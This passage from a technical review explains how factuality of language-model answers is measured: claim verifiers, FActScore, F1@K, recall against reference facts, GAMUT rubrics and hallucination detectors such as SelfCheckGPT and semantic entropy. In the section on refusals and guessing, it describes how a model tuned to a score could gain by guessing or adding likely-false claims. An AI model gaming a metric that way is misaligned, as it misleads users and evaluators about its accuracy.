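Two sentences could together back up the claim "Armstrong was 38 when he landed on the Moon", one giving his date of birth and the other the date of the landing. A document with both dates supports the claim, but an otherwise similar document with only one does not, so the verifier cannot rely on matching words and has to learn to combine the dates.

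The other method starts from a real document, so that the training text is more like the text the verifier will check in use. GPT-4 summarises each third of the document in a sentence. The program then deletes sentences from the document one at a time and checks which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports.

These methods produced 14,000 examples. The best of the original MiniCheck models, which has 770 million parameters, was trained on these and on 21,000 examples from ANLI, an existing dataset about whether one text follows from another. The model scores each document-claim pair, and a claim usually counts as supported if its score is above 0.5. If there are several documents, only one needs to support the claim.

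A large model can do the same job without special training. The prompt contains the document, the claim and an instruction to say whether the document supports the claim. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) added nine worked examples to the prompt and improved nearly every model they tested. The score of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, rose from 85.4% to 88.7%.

The advantage of a small verifier is its price. In 2024, checking about 13,000 claims cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with the smaller MiniCheck. The number of checks grows quickly. A biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 facts, so comparing each fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks.

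Using small claims matters less for judging claims than for searching for evidence. Splitting each claim further before verification raised GPT-4's accuracy by only 0.3 points, lowered that of the best MiniCheck model by 1.4, and multiplied the cost by two to four.

### Results on LLM-AggreFact

The developers of MiniCheck also released LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines existing human-labeled datasets of documents and claims. It started with ten datasets and now has eleven, covering summaries, answers from search engines and other text. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes the task as judging whether evidence documents support a statement. The benchmark supplies the documents, so a high score does not show that a verifier works well with search results.

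Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, tested verifiers on a cleaned version of all eleven datasets plus HoVer, which requires combining facts from several documents. Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, used six of the eleven. Both report macro F1, here the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims:

| Verifier | Twelve datasets (FaithLens) | Six datasets (InFi-Check) |
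|---|---|---|
| FaithLens, 8 billion parameters | 86.4% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Not tested | 85.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0% | 84.8% |
| o3 | 82.1% | 84.8% |
| InFi-Checker, 8 billion parameters | Not tested | 83.7% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 80.7% | 81.4% |

A small trained verifier can therefore roughly match a large general model from late 2025. FaithLens's lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to matter, but checking 1,200 claims costs $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. The two studies share several authors and many of the same scores for other models, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Neither tested the leading models of late 2026.

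These figures are not comparable with those from 2024, when the best original MiniCheck model had a balanced accuracy of 74.7% and GPT-4 had 75.3%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected. The data have since changed, and the MiniCheck model in the table is a larger, later version.

### Supported, contradicted or undetermined

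MiniCheck has only two labels, supported and unsupported, so a claim that the evidence contradicts gets the same label as one that the evidence never mentions. Other evaluators separate the two. Suppose the Apollo passage had a third sentence: "A neighbour of Armstrong's watched the landing on a borrowed television." This is a checkable claim, but suppose that nothing on the web confirms or denies it. The passage now makes nine claims, of which seven are supported, one is contradicted (Armstrong's age) and one is undetermined. Its score depends on the labels and on how the evaluator counts them:

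| Labels and counting rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Supported or not | 7/9 | 0.778 |
| Three labels, undetermined claims count as errors | 7/9 | 0.778 |
| Three labels, undetermined claims left out | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| Three labels, only contradicted claims count as errors | 8/9 | 0.889 |
| Three labels, one per sentence | 1/3 | 0.333 |

The last row uses the rule from *DeepFact*, which counts a sentence as inconclusive or contradicted if any part of it is. Under this rule, only the first sentence of the passage passes.

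FaStFact has five labels: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, not enough evidence and unverifiable. VeriScore combines conflicting and insufficient evidence under one label, "inconclusive", which makes it harder to see why a claim failed. FaStFact's score counts claims with either of these labels as unsupported but leaves out those labelled "unverifiable". That label is meant for opinions and vague statements that the extractor should have removed. The claim about the neighbour should get "not enough evidence". If the verifier labelled it "unverifiable" instead, the score would rise from 0.778 to 0.875.

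The counting rule matters most for obscure subjects, where many claims have no evidence either way. Reporting the number of claims under each label is better than reporting only the score, because readers can then apply the rule they prefer.

### Testing an evaluator against people

Researchers test a verifier by running it on claims that humans have judged and comparing the verdicts. Simple agreement, like a detector's accuracy, can be high even when the verifier finds no errors. If 90 of 100 claims are supported, a verifier that accepts all 100 agrees with the human verdicts 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 50% and its macro F1 is 47%.

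*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also reports the false support rate, the share of unsupported claims that a verifier accepts. Without a search tool or special training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, accepted 89.7% of the unsupported claims in the FaStFact benchmark. An evaluator built on such a verifier would rate almost any answer as accurate.

These tests also depend on correct human labels. Seo and colleagues looked for errors in 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including the LLM-AggreFact datasets. Four language models judged every example, and three model judges then reviewed the reasoning wherever a verdict differed from the human label. People inspected the remaining 344 examples and found that 117 had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous, together about 16% of the 1,749. Removing the ambiguous examples and correcting the wrong labels moved MiniCheck from second to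 fifth among nine verifiers.

In one ambiguous example from a football article, a model treated "Red Devils" and "United" as the same team. This is correct for Manchester United, but a reader who did not know the nickname could reasonably call the claim unsupported. When two annotators first judged the 344 contested examples, they agreed on only 52.4% of them.

Seo and colleagues had already filtered the examples and balanced the labels, so the 16% is not an error rate for the original benchmarks. They also searched for errors only where a model's verdict differed from the label, so they would miss any error that both the models and the original annotators made.

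Experts make mistakes too. In *DeepFact*, researchers with PhD-level expertise checked claims in AI-written reports on their own subjects. Some of the claims were hidden test items with known answers, and four fifths of these items contained planted errors. The experts judged only 60.8% of the test items correctly, so they misjudged at least about a quarter of the planted errors, even if they also misjudged every correct item.

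Huang and colleagues then had AI agents challenge the experts' labels by submitting evidence, and an expert decided whether to change each challenged label. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden items had risen to 90.9%. Experts seem better at judging a specific objection than at finding every error alone, although they also had more time and more evidence by the end.

### Search agents as verifiers

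A search agent decides what to look up and when to stop. EAVer is an 8-billion-parameter model that was trained to do this on 1,447 worked examples, which Claude Opus 4.8 produced with access to the correct verdicts. EAVer groups claims about the same person, thing or event. If it is confident about every claim in a group, it judges them from memory. Otherwise, it searches, writes a short note on what it found and uses the note for the whole group. With one search, EAVer could check both Armstrong's age and whether he was first on the Moon, whereas SAFE would search for each separately.

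The following results are for the FaStFact benchmark, except that the number of searches is an average over two benchmarks:

| Verifier | Searches per answer | Macro F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1% | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9% | 50.3% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 69.3% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 72.2% | 42.1% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 74.1% | 35.9% |

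Claude Opus 4.8, working from memory, did better than the three older search-based evaluators, so a strong model matters more here than a large number of searches. Even EAVer accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. Zheng and colleagues score verdicts only on claims worded closely enough to a claim in the human list. FIRE's claims matched that list much less often than EAVer's, so their verdict scores cover different claims and are harder to compare.

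A query that repeats a claim tends to find pages that agree with it, so an agent may also need to search separately for evidence against the claim. The agent in *ToE* (2026) can choose to run such a search, as well as searches of Wikipedia, academic papers and fact-checking sites. It makes at most five searches per claim.

Checking research reports requires deeper reading than snippets allow. DeepFact-Eval, an agent built by Huang and colleagues, reads the whole report for context, then searches for relevant documents and summarises them. It checks each document for details the summary may have missed, and searches again if the evidence is insufficient. Its accuracy on the DeepFact benchmark was 27.5 points higher than SAFE's. However, agents of this kind also proposed changes to the benchmark's labels, which may have moved the labels closer to the agents' own verdicts.

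## Scoring an open-ended answer

Once each claim has a verdict, a formula combines the verdicts into a score. The simplest one, factual precision, doesn't count what the answer leaves out. Other formulas also count omissions, but they require a standard for what a complete answer contains.

### Factual precision and FActScore

Factual precision is S/n, where S is the number of supported claims and n is the total number of claims, so the Apollo passage scores 7/8 = 0.875. Min and colleagues score a model by averaging this figure over the prompts it answers, excluding those it declines.

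That definition has no term for length, but the FActScore code released by Min (2023) adds one. By default, it multiplies the precision of an answer with ten claims or fewer by exp(1 − 10/n):

| Claims in the answer | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.78 |
| 10 or more | 1.00 |

For the Apollo passage, the multiplier is exp(1 − 10/8) = 0.78, which lowers the score from 0.875 to 0.68. The penalty also makes the score depend more on claim size. If the same passage were split into the four larger claims described earlier, it would score 0.75 × 0.22 = 0.17.

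According to the code's documentation, ten claims correspond to about two sentences, and the penalty rarely changes the ranking of systems. Users can turn it off by setting the constant to zero. The published FActScore results do not seem to include the penalty, since the script for reproducing them takes plain averages. The score without the penalty, which the code also reports, is therefore the better one to compare with published results.

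### What precision leaves out

Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England. It says that she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. Its factual precision is high, although it omits a central part of the story.

Two models can have nearly the same precision but give very different amounts of information. In Min and colleagues' tests of early chatbots, Alpaca 7B had a precision of 39.7% and Vicuna 7B had 38.9%. Alpaca's biographies averaged 17 facts and Vicuna's averaged 46, so the average biography had about 7 supported facts from Alpaca and 18 from Vicuna.

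Precision also tends to fall as answers get longer. Zhao and colleagues found that this happens mainly because models run out of facts they know. A model can therefore raise its precision by stopping early, but brevity alone does not ensure high precision. In an experiment described in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025), a model trained to prefer the shortest answers made very few claims, and its factual precision was still poor.

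An answer can have perfect precision and still be wrong as a whole. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes biographies that combine facts about different people with the same name. FActScore can score such a biography 100% because it checks each claim separately, and each claim is true of one of those people.

### F1@K and the choice of K

F1@K, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced along with SAFE, combines precision with a simple measure of recall:

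- Precision is P = S/n, as before.
- Recall is R = min(S/K, 1), where K is the number of supported claims that an answer needs for full recall.
- F1@K is 2PR/(P + R), or zero if no claim is supported.

As long as S is no larger than K, this simplifies to 2S/(n + K). The Apollo passage then scores 14/(8 + K), which is 0.875 at K = 8 and 0.583 at K = 16.

The evaluator chooses K. Song and colleagues set it separately for each type of prompt, as the median number of claims per answer across the 16 models they tested. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, also use the median number of claims. *FactAlign* (2024) instead uses K = 100, and its prompts ask models for as many details and examples as possible. These choices would change the passage's score a great deal:

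| K | Where it comes from | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Illustration | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 11 | Song and colleagues, for prompts shared by ChatGPT users | 0.636 | 0.737 |
| 16 | Illustration | 0.438 | 0.583 |
| 32 | Song and colleagues, for LongFact | 0.219 | 0.350 |
| 100 | *FactAlign*, for LongFact | 0.070 | 0.130 |

Using the median makes a model's score depend on which other models are in the test. Adding several wordy models raises K, which lowers the score of any answer with fewer supported claims than the new K.

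F1@K also favours long answers, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. In their 2024 tests, the newer of two versions of GPT-3.5 averaged 43.5 and the older 56.0. They attribute the newer version's low score to its shorter answers, which averaged about 9 sentences compared with 16. Penalising short answers may be fair when a question needs a long explanation, but not when it needs only two sentences. Liu and colleagues object to a fixed K for this reason.

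A further problem is that all supported claims count equally towards K. The Apollo passage never mentions Michael Collins, the third astronaut, but adding a sentence about him would raise its recall no more than adding a true sentence about the launch pad.

### Recall against a list of expected facts

An evaluator can instead list the facts that a good answer should contain. Factual recall is then the share of the list that the answer covers. Suppose that the question was "What happened on the Apollo 11 mission?" and that the list contained six facts:

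| Expected fact | In the passage? | Relevance (1–5) | Salience (1–5) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Aldrin landed on the Moon | Yes | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| Armstrong was the first to walk on it | Yes | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| Collins stayed in lunar orbit | No | 4 | 4 | 1.50 |
| The mission launched on 16 July 1969 | Yes | 4 | 3 | 1.25 |
| It returned on 24 July 1969 | No | 4 | 3 | 1.25 |
| The crew brought back lunar samples | No | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |

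Without the ratings and weights, recall is 3/6 = 0.5. With a precision of 0.875, F1 is 0.64. If the list's author had forgotten Collins, recall would rise to 3/5 = 0.6, although the passage would be no better. An incomplete list can also lower recall, since an answer gets no credit for good facts that are not on it.

Liu and colleagues built lists of this kind for the 1,096 questions in FactRBench. For 649 prompts from conversations with chatbots, they collected answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1-405B. They checked the claims with VeriFact and kept the supported ones, an average of about 71 reference facts per prompt. The other 447 questions come from Reddit forums on science, history, engineering and economics, and their reference facts come from at least two popular human answers per question. Liu and colleagues removed questions with too many possible answers,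 such as a request for the ten best restaurants in Tokyo.

Liu and colleagues tested 12 models, all now out of date, including these four:

| Model | Helped supply the reference facts? | Precision, chatbot prompts | Recall, chatbot prompts | Precision, Reddit | Recall, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 85.1% | 77.1% | 80.7% | 16.5% |
| Mistral-123B | No | 85.2% | 67.3% | 77.9% | 16.6% |
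| Qwen2.5-32B | No | 85.1% | 62.8% | 79.4% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% | 73.2% | 13.8% |

On the chatbot prompts, the first three models have almost the same precision but differ by up to 14 points in recall. GPT-4o probably leads partly because of its role in supplying the reference facts, and Liu and colleagues mark such scores as possibly inflated. On the Reddit questions, where people supplied the facts, the lead disappears. But the two sets contain different questions, so comparing them does not show how much of the lead is due to the reference.

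The low recall on Reddit does not necessarily mean that the models gave poor answers. People who answer the same question often choose different facts, and few readers would want one answer to include all of them.

In one FactRBench example, someone asked why English was not the official language of the United States. Llama 3.1-70B correctly replied that the country had no official federal language, but it gave no reasons. Its precision was 100% and its recall 33.7%. An executive order made English the official language in March 2025, so the reply is now out of date. FactRBench checks every model's answers against the same stored web pages, which makes results repeatable, but the stored evidence can become outdated.

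### Weighting facts by importance

*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) takes its reference facts from retrieved documents instead of model answers. A language model extracts the facts, and a clustering step merges near-duplicates. A model then gives each fact two ratings from 1 to 5, for relevance to the question and for salience (how central the fact is to the topic).

To get a fact's weight, they subtract 1 from each of its two ratings, divide each result by 4 and add them. Weighted recall is the total weight of the covered facts divided by the total weight of all the facts. In the Apollo example, this is 5.25/9.00 = 0.58, compared with 0.5 without weights, because the passage includes the two most important facts. They can also use the weights to shorten the list to its most important facts.

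Jafari and colleagues tested six small or older models on biographies, LongFact and LongForm, a set of prompts that a model wrote from existing documents. The models covered a few highly important facts better than they covered the full list. Jafari and colleagues also conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. This holds for biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

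The precision scores are suspiciously low. On biographies, they range from 6% to 14%, while Min and colleagues reported 58% for ChatGPT in 2023. The retrieved documents probably provided too little evidence, so many true claims may have gone unsupported. A biography had about 11 reference facts on average, and the models made 2.5 to 3.3 claims for each fact. Taking the reference from documents instead of having models write it avoids favouring those models, but it makes the scores depend on what the search found.

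The F1 scores from *Beyond Precision* and FactRBench are not comparable either. *Beyond Precision* calculates F1 for each answer and then averages the results, while FactRBench's figures match an F1 calculated from average precision and average recall. Suppose one answer has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.2, and another has the reverse. Each has an F1 of 0.33, so the first method gives 0.33. Average precision and average recall are both 0.6, so the second gives 0.6.

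### GAMUT's structured rubrics

A flat list of facts works poorly for scoring answers to some questions. If someone asks which dishes use an ingredient, two answers can name different dishes and be equally good. If someone asks how an object developed, the order of the steps matters as well as the steps. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) introduces the GAMUT benchmark, which is designed to handle such cases.

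Each GAMUT question has a rubric that describes the parts of a good answer. A part can be a single fact, a list whose items are all required, a list from which some items are enough, an ordered process, or a relationship. Each part also has a label for its importance, which is answer-critical, valuable or context, in descending order. Fixed rules turn the rubric into simple checks, about 15 per question. For example, an answer-critical list of seven acceptable dishes becomes one answer-critical check for naming at least two, plus a valuable check for each dish.

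A language model judges whether the answer meets, partially meets, misses or contradicts each check. Each level of importance then gets its own score:

(met + 0.5 × partially met − 2 × contradicted) / (met + partially met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

The final score is a weighted average of the three levels. Here is how it would work for the Apollo passage with an invented rubric of eight checks:

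| Level and weight | Checks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-critical, 0.6 | Landing by Armstrong and Aldrin (met), first to walk (met), Collins in orbit (missing) | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Valuable, 0.3 | Launch date (met), return date (missing), Armstrong aged 38 (contradicted) | (1 − 2)/(1 + 1 + 2) = −0.25 |
| Context, 0.1 | Launch site (met), lunar samples (missing) | 1/2 = 0.50 |

The total is 0.6 × 0.67 − 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.375. If the rubric had no check on Armstrong's age, the total would be 0.60, because GAMUT does not penalise errors on points that the rubric leaves out. It measures completeness, so an evaluator needs a separate measure of precision to catch those errors.

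GAMUT has 1,813 questions in ten everyday domains, such as food, plants, vehicles and local places. Each question goes with a photograph, most of them taken with smart glasses. A text-only version names the subject instead, which makes it closer to the other benchmarks described here. Chen and colleagues tested 14 models, including these four:

| Model | Score with image | Score, text only | Checks missed (with image) | Checks contradicted (with image) |
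|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 73.7% | 29.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1% | 59.9% | 38.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 58.5% | 42.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 33.0% | 47.2% | 39.8% | 8.7% |

All four models missed far more checks than they contradicted. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted the fewest but missed more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so ranking them only by contradictions would reverse their order.

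Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the questions and rubrics and judged the answers. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged them instead, the ranking stayed the same and Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 58.7%, so Gemini does not seem to have favoured its own answers when judging. But both judges used the same rubrics, and Gemini may do well partly because the rubrics contain facts that it tends to find and include. People checked and revised the rubrics in two rounds, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. A stronger test would repeat the comparison with rubrics drafted by another model.

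### Refusals, guesses and stated uncertainty

The three scores treat a refusal differently:

| Response | FActScore | F1@K | GAMUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model declines to answer | Left out of the average | 0 | 0 |
| The model answers and gets everything wrong | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Leaving refusals out of the score helps models that decline the hard questions. In Min and colleagues' human-scored test, ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts and InstructGPT only 0.5%. Their FActScores were 58.3% and 42.5%. Counting each refusal as zero would change the scores to 50.0% and 42.3%, halving the gap. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of facts along with the score.

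An evaluator also has to recognise refusals. The FActScore code has an optional refusal detector, which is off by default. Its general version looks for answers that begin with "I'm sorry" or contain "provide more", so it would miss "I have no reliable information about this person". The extractor might then turn that sentence into a claim for the verifier to judge.

Counting refusals as zero creates the opposite problem, because a guess can raise the score but never lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that most benchmarks reward guessing in this way and so encourage models to hallucinate. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. One declines the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 of them right. The model that guesses has an accuracy of 70% with 30 errors, and the model that declines has an accuracy of 60%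 with no errors.

Their remedy is to tell the model how confident it should be before it answers, and to set the penalty for errors to match. If the required confidence is t, a correct answer scores 1 point, a refusal scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75, each error deducts 3 points, so the guesser would score 70 − 90 = −20 and the cautious model would score 60.

In a long answer, a model can leave out one doubtful claim without refusing the whole question. The scores for three versions of the Apollo passage show how much each formula rewards doing so:

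| Armstrong's age in the passage | Factual precision | F1@K, K = 16 | GAMUT, with the invented rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 0.667 | 0.650 |
| Left out | 1.00 | 0.609 | 0.550 |
| Wrong | 0.875 | 0.583 | 0.375 |

Under factual precision, stating the age doesn't raise the score even if it is correct, so it is better to leave it out if there is any chance it is wrong. Under F1@K, stating the age raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above 30%. For an answer with fewer than K supported claims, this threshold is half the answer's current F1@K, so a model tuned for this score could gain by adding claims more likely to be false than true. With the GAMUT rubric, the threshold is 64%.

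But a large penalty can push a model to decline questions it would usually get right, and many people would prefer an imperfect answer to none. The right threshold depends on the use, since a wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong film date. A model can follow a stated threshold only if it can estimate its own confidence fairly well.

None of these formulas has a term for stated uncertainty. If the passage said that Armstrong was "probably 39", an extractor might drop "probably", and the error would lower the score as much as a confident one. GAMUT gives partial credit, but for correct answers that are imprecise, such as naming a plant's genus without its species. An evaluator who wants to reward honest doubt has to keep words such as "probably" in the claims and decide how to score them.

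### The main benchmarks

Benchmarks for open-ended answers differ in their subjects, in where the evidence comes from and in whether they penalise omissions:

| Benchmark | Prompts | Subjects | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 183 people with human labels, 500 more without | Biographies | Factual precision against Wikipedia |
| LongFact | 2,280 | 38 topics, with prompts about objects and concepts | Usually F1@K |
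| FactRBench | 1,096 | Real questions from chatbot users and Reddit | Precision, and recall of reference facts |
| GAMUT | 1,813 | Ten everyday domains | Completeness, with a penalty for contradictions |

GPT-4 generated the LongFact prompts, so they may not resemble what people ask. Studies also use LongFact differently. *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024) uses 250 of the prompts about objects. *FactAlign* also uses prompts about objects, but takes its evidence from Wikipedia instead of Google Search. Song and colleagues test each model on 50 prompts, while Jafari and colleagues use 200 and score recall against their own reference facts. A LongFact score is therefore hard to interpret unless the prompts, the evidence source and K are reported with it.

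HALoGEN, which Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues released in 2025, covers a wider range of tasks. Its 10,923 prompts span nine domains, including programming, summarisation and scientific references, and each domain has its own automatic verifier. For example, a program can check whether the software packages a model imports exist. A model should decline some prompts, such as a request to describe a meeting between two historical figures whose lives never overlapped, so HALoGEN can count a refusal as a success on some prompts and a failure on others.

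*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's FACTS suite, which averages the scores from four tests: questions about images, short questions answered from memory, questions that need a search, and long answers based on a supplied document. The document test, FACTS Grounding, measures faithfulness. It first rejects answers that do not meet the user's request, so a short, evasive answer cannot pass just by avoiding errors. The image test is the closest to GAMUT. Chen and colleagues explain that it uses human-written reference facts but sorts them only into essential and non-essential.

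GAMUT's results, published in August 2026, are the most recent given here, but they do not include the leading models of late 2026. The scores from FActScore, FactRBench and Song and colleagues' tests are for models two or more generations old. These scores still show how the formulas behave, but they are not useful for choosing a model today.

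## Detecting errors without outside evidence

Another group of detectors looks only at the model that wrote the answer, because searching for evidence takes time and some questions have no source to search. Some of these detectors ask the model the same question again and compare the answers. Others read numbers from inside the model, such as the probability it gave each word. Both approaches look for signs of guessing, so they miss mistakes that the model repeats with confidence.

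### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, start from the idea that a model tends to repeat facts it has learned but guesses differently each time when it has not learned them. Their method scores each sentence of an answer:

1. The model writes the answer as usual.
2. It answers the same prompt 20 more times, with a setting that makes the output vary.
3. For each new answer, a language model says whether that answer supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5.
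4. The average is the sentence's score, and a higher score means a more likely error.

If 14 of the 20 new answers failed to support a sentence, the sentence would score 0.70. A new answer that left out the fact would count against the sentence as much as one that contradicted it. A version that needs less compute uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which predicts whether one text implies or contradicts another, and ignores the model's "neither" option. The version that needs the least compute looks for words in the sentence that rarely appear in the new answers.

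The test data were 238 passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences, a much higher rate than current models would produce. The first few sampled answers gave most of the benefit, since using 4 instead of 20 lowered the correlation between the method's passage scores and the human scores only from 0.78 to 0.76.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how much a model's answers to a question vary in meaning. They sample ten answers and group them by meaning. They count two answers as meaning the same thing if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall into one group. The score is the entropy of the groups.

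Suppose a model answers the question "How old was Neil Armstrong when he landed on the Moon?" ten times. Seven answers say 38, two say 39 and one says 37. The groups have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural. The score would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10 = 2.30 if all ten differed. This discrete version only counts answers. The standard version also uses the probabilities the model gave them, and the two perform similarly.

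The entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, so it is 0.80 whether the user saw "38" or "37". Scoring each answer by the fraction of samples that disagree with it, as in SelfCheckGPT, would give 0.3 for "38" and 0.9 for "37".

The grouping can also go wrong. When asked when BSkyB's digital service was launched, a model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method put these answers in different groups and wrongly reported a likely error.

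A long answer has to be split into claims before the method can be applied. Two correct accounts of Apollo 11 might differ because one mentions Michael Collins and the other the launch site. Neither implies the other, so ten such accounts could form ten groups and reach the maximum entropy even if no fact is in doubt. Regenerating one sentence at a time has the same problem, because the new sentence may be about something else.

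Farquhar and colleagues therefore split the answer into claims and, for each claim, have a language model write questions that the claim would answer. The original model answers each question three times. They calculate the entropy of those three answers plus the claim, then average it over the claim's questions. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

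### Token probabilities and activations

A language model gives every possible next token a probability before it picks one. If the chosen token has probability *p*, then −log *p* measures how unexpected it was. A detector can average this value over the tokens in a sentence or take the highest one. Perplexity, a common score, is the exponential of the average.

Averaging the negative log-probabilities of a sentence's tokens can hide a small error. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.9 and one, a wrong age, with a probability of 0.2. The average is 0.26 and the maximum is 1.61. If the age had also had a probability of 0.9, both would have been 0.11. The maximum is therefore much more sensitive to a single improbable token, whether that token is an error or just an unusual choice of word.

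Manakul and colleagues compared these signals on the GPT-3 passages. The first two columns give the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over different levels of recall. Random guessing would score 73.0% in the first and 29.7% in the second:

| Detector | Sentences with any error | Major errors in passages not wholly invented | Correlation with human passage scores |
|---|---|---|---|
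| SelfCheckGPT, prompted | 93.4% | 53.2% | 0.78 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 92.5% | 45.2% | 0.74 |
| GPT-3's own probabilities, average | 83.2% | 38.9% | 0.57 |
| LLaMA-30B's probabilities, average | 75.4% | 30.3% | 0.22 |
| Prompted check against Wikipedia text | 93.6% | 65.3% | 0.86 |

LLaMA-30B's probabilities were little better than guessing at detecting errors in the passages, which it did not write. Manakul and colleagues suggest that models differ in style, so one model can assign low probability to ordinary words written by another. In the last row, the opening paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article replaces the 20 samples. This barely helps in the first column, where most sentences are wrong, but helps a good deal with the harder cases in the second.

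Other detectors use hidden activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes for each token. Researchers collect answers labelled correct or hallucinated, record the activations, and train a small classifier, often called a probe, to predict the label. A trained probe adds almost no computation, but training it requires labelled examples, and using it requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give for closed models.

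Since the model computes activations as it generates text, a probe can score an answer before the model finishes it. MIND (2024) was designed for real-time use. The detector in *CORTEX* (2026) scores each token, which could in principle show where in a long answer a hallucination begins.

Good token scores are hard to get, however. Preiß (*Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, 2025) trained probes on long texts that contained hidden false facts. The probes labelled up to 96% of the text correctly but did not locate the false spans precisely. High accuracy is easy to reach when nearly all the text is correct. Probes that classified whole texts also failed to generalise from one benchmark to another, although training on two benchmarks in turn sometimes reduced the loss.

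### AUROC

Most of these detectors return a score rather than a yes-or-no label, and researchers usually compare them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Suppose a detector scores seven answers:

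| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Three hallucinated answers | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Four correct answers | 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 |

There are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer. The hallucinated answer with a score of 0.9 outscores all four correct answers, the one with 0.6 outscores three, and the one with 0.3 outscores two. The AUROC is therefore (4 + 3 + 2)/12 = 0.75. A tied pair would count as half.

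AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not say where to set the threshold for flagging an answer. Halving every score would leave it at 0.75, but a threshold of 0.5 would then flag nothing. With the original scores, the choice of threshold matters a great deal:

| Threshold | Hallucinated answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
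| 0.50 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

AUROC also doesn't change with how common hallucinations are, although the share of warnings that are right does. At the middle threshold, the detector flags two thirds of hallucinated answers and a quarter of correct ones. If half of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, it flags 333 hallucinated answers and 125 correct ones, so 73% of its warnings are right. If only 2% are hallucinated, it flags about 13 hallucinated answers and 245 correct ones, so only 5% of its warnings are right.

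*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested 600 answers from four small models and found that the hallucination rate varied 37-fold across three subject areas. The best of six detectors, which asked the model to judge its own answer, had an AUROC of only 0.69. Three of the others, including semantic entropy, tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than incorrect ones, and a user without labelled data would not know to reverse the scores.

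### HaluEval and whole-answer labels

Computing AUROC for whole answers requires a label for each answer. HaluEval, released in 2023, contains 35,000 examples from question answering, dialogue and summarisation. Belikova and Rykov class it as synthetic because its makers deliberately generated hallucinated answers and then filtered them. This produces many errors at low cost, but a detector may learn to recognise how the errors were made. It is also a problem for methods that look for uncertainty, because a model told to write a false answer may have had low uncertainty about the true one.

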